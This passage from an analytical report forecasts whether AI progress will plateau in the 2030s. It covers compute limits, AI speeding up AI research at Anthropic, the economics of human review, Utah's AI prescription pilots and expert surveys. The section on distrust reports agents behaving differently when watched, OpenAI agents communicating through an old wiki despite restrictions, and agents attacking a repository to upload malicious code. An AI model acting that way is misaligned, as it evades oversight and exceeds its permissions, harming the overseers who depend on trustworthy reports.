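The restraint would also have to cover research, because companies could keep improving their models in private if governments blocked only releases. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if governments capped only the size of training runs, the horizon would still double every 14 months instead of every 7, because experiments would keep producing better methods. To come near a plateau, governments would have to freeze all the compute used for AI research, including experiments, and prevent AI labour from replacing it.

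No country could delay AI progress alone for long. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. If the United States froze its stock and China doubled its own every year, China would catch up in under three years. Tighter export controls could lengthen that time, but a freeze lasting through the 2030s would need China's agreement and some way for each side to check that the other was complying.

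Political support for anything so strict is weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), proposed a milder slowdown and promised that even then "progress will still seem fast". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the milder proposal and that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A serious accident could persuade both governments to agree, but their agreement would have to survive about ten years of elections, rivalry and commercial pressure.

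## Whether AI speeds up AI research

If money and chips become scarcer around 2030, AI could make up some of the loss by doing part of the research itself. Better AI contributes more research, which produces better AI. This research feedback loop works against the tendency for improvements to become harder to find.

### A model of the loop

Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out this loop, but it is easy to add. Let research effort, E, depend on the efficiency of training methods, A:

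E = X × A^s

Here X is the effort that people and chips supply, and s is how strongly better AI adds to it. If s is 0.5, doubling A raises research effort by 41%. Putting this into the model gives

growth rate of A ∝ X^λ × A^(λs − β)

As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If X stays constant, the outcome depends on the strength of the loop, r = λs/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

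For example, suppose the first doubling of A takes a year, and each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before. The table shows what happens depending on how much each doubling of A also raises research output.

| Research output after each doubling | r | First three doublings | Doublings in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as high | 1.3 | 12, 10 and 8 months | No limit |
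| 2 times as high | 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 |
| 1.5 times as high | 0.6 | 12, 16 and 21 months | 5 |
| Unchanged (no loop) | 0 | 12, 24 and 48 months | 3 |

In the top row, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Real research would reach some other limit first, such as the time an experiment takes. In the third row, progress slows, but the decade still includes two more doublings than it would without the loop.

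### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of AI speeding up AI research at a single company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount and agent use, and data on how fast training methods were improving. They also held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff.

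The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the recent trend in METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its researchers would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

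METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

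The public evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research is indirect. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a company speeds up less than its individual researchers do, since a researcher who codes 12 times faster may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

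In July, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the effect from code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. If code and all other work contribute equally to research, and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. If half the new code were padding, the factor would be 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

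METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data. A 12-month outlook is also weak evidence about the 2030s, since growth in compute is not expected to slow until about 2028.

Outsiders can check little of this and have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the full statement.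 NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements.

According to Zvi, however, METR's team had not predicted a substantial acceleration. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

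### Catching up with OpenAI

The acceleration could have little to do with AI's help. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that the best models began improving twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, because OpenAI sped up. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too weak at the time.

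After OpenAI's progress accelerated, its best score rose by almost 15 points a year up to GPT-5, close to the frontier's overall rate of 14. Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year is about twice as high, but that figure comes from Anthropic's internal index, which is not identical to Epoch's.

METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls, from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis.

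Catching up cannot fully explain Anthropic's acceleration, because it continued after Anthropic took the lead. Claude Fable 5 held the record on Epoch AI's public index in June 2026, and the record then rose at about 28 points a year until November. A late start with reinforcement learning could still explain that growth, but only if the technique worked nearly twice as well at Anthropic as it had at OpenAI.

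A large new model may also have caused a one-time jump. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump would account for only part of the acceleration, so AI speeding up research could still explain the rest.

OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration at OpenAI. This is weak evidence against AI being the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, because agent hours per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold only between May and October 2026, and much of the benefit would appear in models released later. If OpenAI's scores still rise by about 15 points a year through 2027, Anthropic's speed-up probably had some other cause.

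### Spending more on research

According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in AI companies' spending and other research inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they left open how much of the gain came from AI.

Their finding seems to conflict with METR's, but METR only ruled out faster growth in training compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, staff, training data and its own use of agents, which is growth in X in the model. If X grows twice as fast for long enough, A will also grow twice as fast, even without help from AI.

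Part of the disagreement may be about accounting. Anthropic pays for the chips its agents run on, much as it pays its researchers' salaries. An economist can count that spending as an input, while METR can count the resulting work as AI's contribution. The difference matters for a forecast of the 2030s because growth that comes from rising budgets would slow when budgets stopped rising, but a company could keep doing research with the better models it had already built.

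### Naam's estimate of the loop's strength

In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the model, that would put r between 0.1 and 0.2 today. Naam accepts that AI makes researchers more productive and that strong models can train and improve smaller ones. He also expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but with diminishing returns. He doubts that the process would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

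The estimate depends on how much better AI adds to research effort and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues put λ/β at 0.95, which makes r equal to 0.95 × s. With that value, Naam's range implies that doubling the efficiency of AI adds only 8% to 16% to research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency would have to slightly more than double research effort.

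Naam's evidence that AI adds so little includes the rate at which OpenAI's agents finish research jobs alone, and a chart from Anthropic. According to the chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completes none autonomously. By contrast, in a post that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates the trend in Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible. Both can be right about today's AI, because Naam is describing its current level while Todd is projecting how it will improve.

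If the trend continues, s will not stay small. Suppose AI takes over all the work of researchers, and doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If research needed only their labour, s would be 1 and r would be 0.95, almost enough for the loop to sustain itself. If labour supplied half of the effort and experiments the rest, r would be about 0.5. Naam's estimate is therefore a poor guide to how strong the loop would be after full automation, but full automation would not necessarily lead to runaway growth.

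METR's findings suggest a stronger loop than Naam's, at least at Anthropic. If METR's guess about AI's share is right, Anthropic is progressing about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better methods supply about half of all progress, and larger training runs supply the rest directly. To speed up total progress by 60%, AI would have to make methods improve more than twice as fast. If that lasted, r would be about 0.55. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration gives an r of about 0.3 to 0.7, which is above Naam's range but below 1.

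These values would be too high if Anthropic got a one-time boost from adopting coding agents. In the model, if such a boost doubles the pace at which methods improve while compute keeps growing fourfold a year, half the extra speed disappears within four to seven months, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. After a one-time boost, Anthropic's growth should therefore have fallen most of the way back to its old rate by late 2027. If growth is still twice the old rate then, and spending has not grown faster, a lasting loop is much more likely.

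### Why the last human tasks matter

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a further reason to expect the loop to strengthen slowly. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, they model an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. They base the model on the history of major US industries, where machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but remarkably slowly, because the remaining slow tasks, or "weak links", hold back the rest.

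If a research project has ten stages that take a month each, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the project takes one month instead of ten. Making AI even faster at those nine stages saves no more time. The feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, then stops strengthening until AI can speed up the tenth stage too. In AI research, that stage might be waiting for a long training run to finish, or choosing which experiments to run, since models still do poorly on most tests of judgement.

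Weak links therefore support Naam's view as long as people have to do an important part of the work. But if AI learned to do the last human stage, research could speed up suddenly after years in which better models had made little difference. Stages that depend on physical processes, such as building chips or running an experiment for a fixed time, would remain.

### What a weak loop would add in the 2030s

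Naam expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he does not predict a plateau. Noah Smith, who runs Noahpinion, is agnostic about runaway growth but thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way.

A loop with r below 1 cannot keep progress going at a constant pace by itself, but it amplifies whatever growth people and chips provide. If X grows steadily, the growth of A settles at

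growth of A = (λ/β × growth of X) / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, training methods improve twice as fast as they would without the loop. The table applies this to two of the compute scenarios from Whitfill and colleagues' model. Both columns show how many times the time horizon would double in ten years. The ranges in the last column cover λ from 1 down to 0.5.

| Strength of the loop, r | Spending flat, chips improve 49% a year | No growth in compute |
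|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 5.1 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| 0.15 (Naam) | 5.5 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| 0.55 (from METR's central estimate) | 8.1 | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| 0.7 (from METR's upper figure) | 10.9 | 3.4 to 4.7 |

At Naam's strength, the loop has little effect. If spending stays flat, the horizon grows 46-fold in ten years, compared with 34-fold without the loop, and nearly all of the growth comes from better chips. At the strength implied by METR's central estimate, the horizon grows about 280-fold, doubling every 15 months instead of every two years. The loop would then make up for much of the lost growth in spending.

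The last column comes closer to a plateau. With no growth in compute and a feedback loop of Naam's strength, the horizon would double only two or three times in the decade. At METR's central estimate, it would double three or four times, which is still slow but would lengthen a one-week horizon to two to four months. A long freeze on compute would therefore slow progress less as AI took over more of the research.

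However, the time horizon covers mostly software, as does much of the evidence for the loop. METR warns that AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate Anthropic's progress on other work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson suspects that gains in mathematics and coding will not carry over far to other fields, so developers may have to train systems separately for each kind of work. If he is right, AI could speed up its own development throughout the 2030s and still need close supervision in most other jobs.

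## Why people may keep AI supervised

People may keep supervising AI even in jobs it could do alone. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, is the best-known argument that they will and should. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. The essay does not predict that AI will stop improving, though interest in it surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025.

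### Slow adoption and growing ability

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from research to economic effects into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, which spread through society as companies reorganise and laws and habits change. Faster invention does little to shorten the later stages.

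Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised and trained workers. The benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. A similar delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would last until the early 2060s.

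These reasons for supervision don't depend on AI capabilities leveling off. "AI as Normal Technology" accepts that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because of everything that has to happen after a capability exists. Their argument therefore supports a plateau in autonomy, and only for as long as those later steps remain slow.

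The essay also discusses how AI gains ability through practice. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could increase the amount of driving. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company. If people allow AI little practice in high-stakes work, its ability at that work could grow slowly while its benchmark scores keep rising.

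Narayanan has since become more open to one exception, recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide described the field as nowhere close to achieving it, though it acknowledged in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that people should take the possibility seriously and that the framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

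### When a human check is worth its cost

Suppose a share p of an agent's jobs contain a harmful error, a reviewer catches a share d of those errors, each error causes a loss L, and each review costs c. Reviewing every job pays as long as

p × d × L > c

If reviewing a job done by AI costs $10 and catches 90% of errors, and an error costs $100 to fix, review stops paying once fewer than one job in nine contains an error. If an error costs $100,000, review pays until the rate falls below one in 9,000. An improvement from one error in five jobs to one in a thousand would therefore end routine review where errors cost $100, but not where they cost $100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 9,000 would take about 27,000 jobs without an error.

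Liability determines how much of L the person or company using the AI bears. A doctor who acts on a chatbot's bad advice can face a malpractice claim and professional discipline. The 2025 guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but notes that this includes tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Developers might come to share the risk. According to Transformer, the draft SAFE AI Act would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

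Organisations also have reason to doubt a developer's estimate of p. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour for decisions such as criminal risk assessment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models are harder to test for every situation.

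Licensing rules can require a qualified person to check AI's work even when the check costs more than it saves. Even if AI improves, the requirement remains until a regulator or legislature changes it.

Distrust can be the hardest obstacle to remove. A manager who samples an honest but imperfect agent's work can assume that the rest contains errors at about the same rate. This inference fails if the agent behaves differently when it expects someone to check. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. After incidents like these, a long record of good work is weaker evidence that supervision is unnecessary. The 2025 essay treats deception as an engineering problem that developers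 can test for, and notes that AI helps detect it. Supervision could last much longer if those tests proved unreliable.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. The patient scans their face with an app and enters a medical history. The AI scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber but waived that requirement for the pilot, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

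Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Both pilots loosen supervision in the same order. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the number of patients in each of the first two stages of Doctronic's pilot.

| Physician's role | Acne prescriptions (Nolla) | Renewals (Doctronic) |
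|---|---|---|
| Reviews before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Reviews afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Checks a sample | All later patients | All later patients |

News reports differ on the last stage at Nolla. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

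The early stages can detect only common errors. If physicians found no serious mistake in 100 patients, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3%. With none in 500, the limit would be 0.6%. If physicians reviewed a 10% sample, they would see a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 only about once in 10,000 patients. There are other safeguards. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours and tell the state how often its AI agrees with the physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

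A clean record of 500 patients may be enough for acne creams, because the likely harm is small. The AI can choose from only eight topical medicines, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and the pilot excludes patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. For a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, 500 patients would be far too few.

The company wants less checking because of what it costs. Nolla charges about $5 a month for the app, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. If a physician's time cost $150 an hour, a two-minute review would use up a month's fee. Reviewing only one prescription in ten would lower the average cost to 50 cents per prescription.

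Opposition has slowed this loosening but not stopped it. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the second stage. The state later dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews. The American Medical Association still objects to AI practising medicine alone.

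The acne pilot lasts one year and could be extended by two more, so these eight medicines could remain in a single-state trial until late 2029. If regulators moved through medicine at this pace, one narrow use at a time, AI would still be closely supervised in much of the field in the late 2030s. But states can run trials in parallel, and Utah has also approved pilots for refilling medicines and for pelvic-floor therapy. The companies running those two pilots need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

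### How much autonomy users grant

No licensing law requires most programmers to supervise their coding agents, so they can loosen supervision whenever they want. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how they do this. Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the main results by experience.

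| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Work steps the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

The experienced users in the first row had completed roughly 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change of strategy rather than growing distrust. Users who approve every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt it. Even so, in more than half of their sessions, experienced users did not approve everything automatically. Part of the difference may also arise because people who trusted the agent from the start are probably more likely to reach 750 sessions.

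The longest 0.1% of stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to CFA UK's repost of the study. That implies a doubling time of about three and a half months, slightly shorter than METR's recent figure for time horizons. But the median stayed at about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*. Running time is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

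The longest stretches of autonomous work grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic concluded that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the smooth growth does suggest that autonomy depends on users' habits and trust as well as on the models' ability. If so, autonomy could keep increasing for a while even if models stopped improving.

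Later data from OpenAI show people delegating larger jobs. By May 2026, 25.6% of the individual users OpenAI sampled had given its Codex agent at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and 70.2% had given it at least one estimated to take more than an hour. An AI model made these estimates, and the figures don't measure how closely people checked the results. Delegation was also spreading beyond programmers, as the number of individual users who were not developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025.

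Consumers can now give agents access to their money too. On 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The share of purchases that agents make without confirmation, and the largest amount users allow, would be better measures of trust, because setting up an account doesn't mean letting an agent spend without asking.

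### What adoption figures can show

Surveys of ordinary workplaces suggest much slower change than these products do. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37%.

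These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that organisations change slowly, but they are not evidence that ability has stopped growing. McKinsey's figure stayed flat while the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising. Use can also spread while ability stays the same, as people find more uses for the models they already have. A flat adoption curve in 2033 would therefore be very weak evidence of whether AI had reached a plateau.

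The surveys also don't measure autonomy. A firm where one employee asks a chatbot for advice and a firm whose agents run its customer service may both count as using AI. Hours of use are more informative and can be surprisingly low. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Their 2025 guide adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

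### Competition and nominal supervision

One argument that supervision won't last is that a company that removes the human reviewer can charge less and respond faster, so its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Unger and Narayanan, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), argue that developers could build AI to strengthen teams of people instead of replacing them, but accept that economic incentives help push the field towards automation.

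Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar concession in the 2025 essay. They expect human approval of every action either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They think people can keep control with less effort through methods such as audits, alarms that call a person when something unusual happens, limits on what an agent can access, and automatic shutdowns. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. In that future, people remain in charge, but agents complete long stretches of work alone. This would not be a slow plateau as defined here, because the definition requires frequent supervision.

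Competition sometimes favours more careful companies. Cruise lost its permits after an accident while the more cautious Waymo expanded, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was a large part of the reason. They also point to steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Their counterexample is social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. These cases suggest supervision will last longest where an AI's mistakes are easy to see and trace, as in a crash or a wrong prescription. It will probably disappear sooner in work such as hiring or marketing, where a bad decision may never be noticed.

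Supervision can also become a formality while remaining compulsory. A reviewer with an eight-hour day and 100 decisions to approve has almost five minutes for each. If AI raises the number to 10,000, the reviewer has less than three seconds. The reviewer still signs every decision, but the AI in effect makes them all. Nolla's chief executive says Utah's acne prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even after clinicians stop approving each one.

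Supervision gets harder as AI becomes more capable if the reviewer cannot follow the work. Alpöge was not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out, but the proof-checking program Lean could verify them. A manager reviewing an AI's business plan has no such program, and may approve the plan mainly because the AI's last twenty turned out well.

Official records could show that people approved nearly all AI work throughout the 2030s, even if AI had been working almost alone for years. A low rate of corrections could mean either that the AI was reliable or that nobody was reading its work. Employers and regulators could tell which by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

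## What expert surveys and forecasters expect

Experts in the main surveys estimate when AI will reach some milestone or how far it will have come by 2030. They are not asked how likely it is to plateau through the 2030s, so readers have to work out what the estimates imply about a plateau. Surveyed experts expect much slower progress than the small groups that forecast AI full time do. Since 2025, however, most experts' forecasts of AI's measured abilities have been too low.

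### Who is on the expert panel

The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. At its launch it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry employees worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also asks the same questions of about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments to forecast world events.

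*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report, describes a project to find out what people believe about AI and why. Panellists give numerical forecasts and written reasons each month. For many questions, they give a range as well as a median, such as the years by which they think an event has a 25% and a 75% chance of happening. The institute plans to continue the panel until 2028, which will let it check whose forecasts were right.

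Economists on the panel were no more sceptical than computer scientists. When the institute compared pairs of expert groups on each question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The large disagreements were within each profession. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

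### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

In its first wave, LEAP described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. All three concern what AI can do, whether or not people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional would be paid for the same time.

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It matches a competent assistant on clearly described tasks of up to an hour, writes good literature reviews and can book a family holiday. It rarely finds new ways to solve hard problems, so people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. Household robots can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software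 engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario lies between the two.

The slow scenario therefore requires a good deal of progress beyond the AI of 2025, so it is not a plateau. Parts of it are already out of date. AI produced major mathematical breakthroughs in 2026, but robots were still failing at most household tasks. Panellists voting in 2030 could face similarly mixed results and would have to decide which abilities matter most. Those who thought AI had stalled completely would also choose the slow scenario, because it is the lowest option.

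The average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first presented these figures as the scenarios' probabilities, but the experts were estimating what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Critics pointed out that an expected vote share differs from a probability, since a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

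Suppose a panellist thinks slow progress has a probability P. If it happens, a share v of the panel will choose "slow", and if it does not, a share w will choose it anyway. The expected share is then

P × v + (1 − P) × w

With v at 70%, the answer is 28% whether P is 10% and w is 23%, or P is 40% and w is zero. The published average is consistent with both, so readers can't work out the panel's probability of slow progress from it.

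A co-author of the report replied that asking people to predict the panel's later verdict makes it possible to reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective measure. The co-author also defended treating the results as the probability that a scenario would be the best match, arguing that a crowd's judgement tends to be accurate, and stressed that this was only one of many questions. This is a fair defence of asking the question, but the percentage of panellists who choose a scenario can still differ from the probability that it is the best match. The institute has since reworded the report to describe the figures as the percentage of panellists who will choose each scenario.

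Economists in a separate 2026 survey assigned a 39% probability to slow progress by 2030, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. That looks more pessimistic than LEAP, but the difference is hard to interpret because economists within LEAP answered much as its other participants did. It may come from who took part or how the question was worded. Slow progress up to 2030 is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a plateau in the 2030s, since AI could make moderate progress by 2030 and then stall, or make slow progress and then speed up.

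Germany's appliedAI Institute estimated a 5% chance of a plateau over 36 months. A plateau of that length could end by about 2030. If each later three-year period carried the same risk, the chance of at least one such plateau by the end of 2039 would be about one in five. A plateau lasting most of the decade would be much less likely, unless its cause also made it likely to persist.

### When the panel expects AGI

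The panel most recently forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform 90% of professionals, by the standard of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The panel predicted when most of its members would agree that such a system existed.

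In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, to which the experts give a median probability of 80%. Multiplying by that 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the two medians may come from different people. Even so, these experts collectively think the 2030s will probably end without AGI. They could hold this view without expecting a plateau, because a system that outperformed most professionals in 95% of office occupations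 but failed in the rest would be far more capable than the AI of 2026 and still not meet the definition of AGI.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons are better evidence of how fast it expects AI to improve. When the survey opened, the longest horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and gave even odds that AI would reach 8 hours by 2030. The superforecasters' medians were 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2028, and the public's were 3 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2037.

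Together, the experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every 7 months. Growth from 3.4 to 8 hours is only 1.2 more doublings, so if it takes until some time in 2030, each doubling takes between two and a half and just over three years. That is slower than Whitfill and colleagues' model projects if spending on compute stops growing. At the pace the experts' answers imply, there would be three or four doublings in a decade, which is close to a plateau.

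The experts may really expect this. But some may have doubted that METR would have tasks hard enough to show an 8-hour horizon. Others may have been cautious about a date several years away without comparing that forecast with their forecast for December. Asking them to forecast the horizon at the end of each year to 2035 would show which explanation is right.

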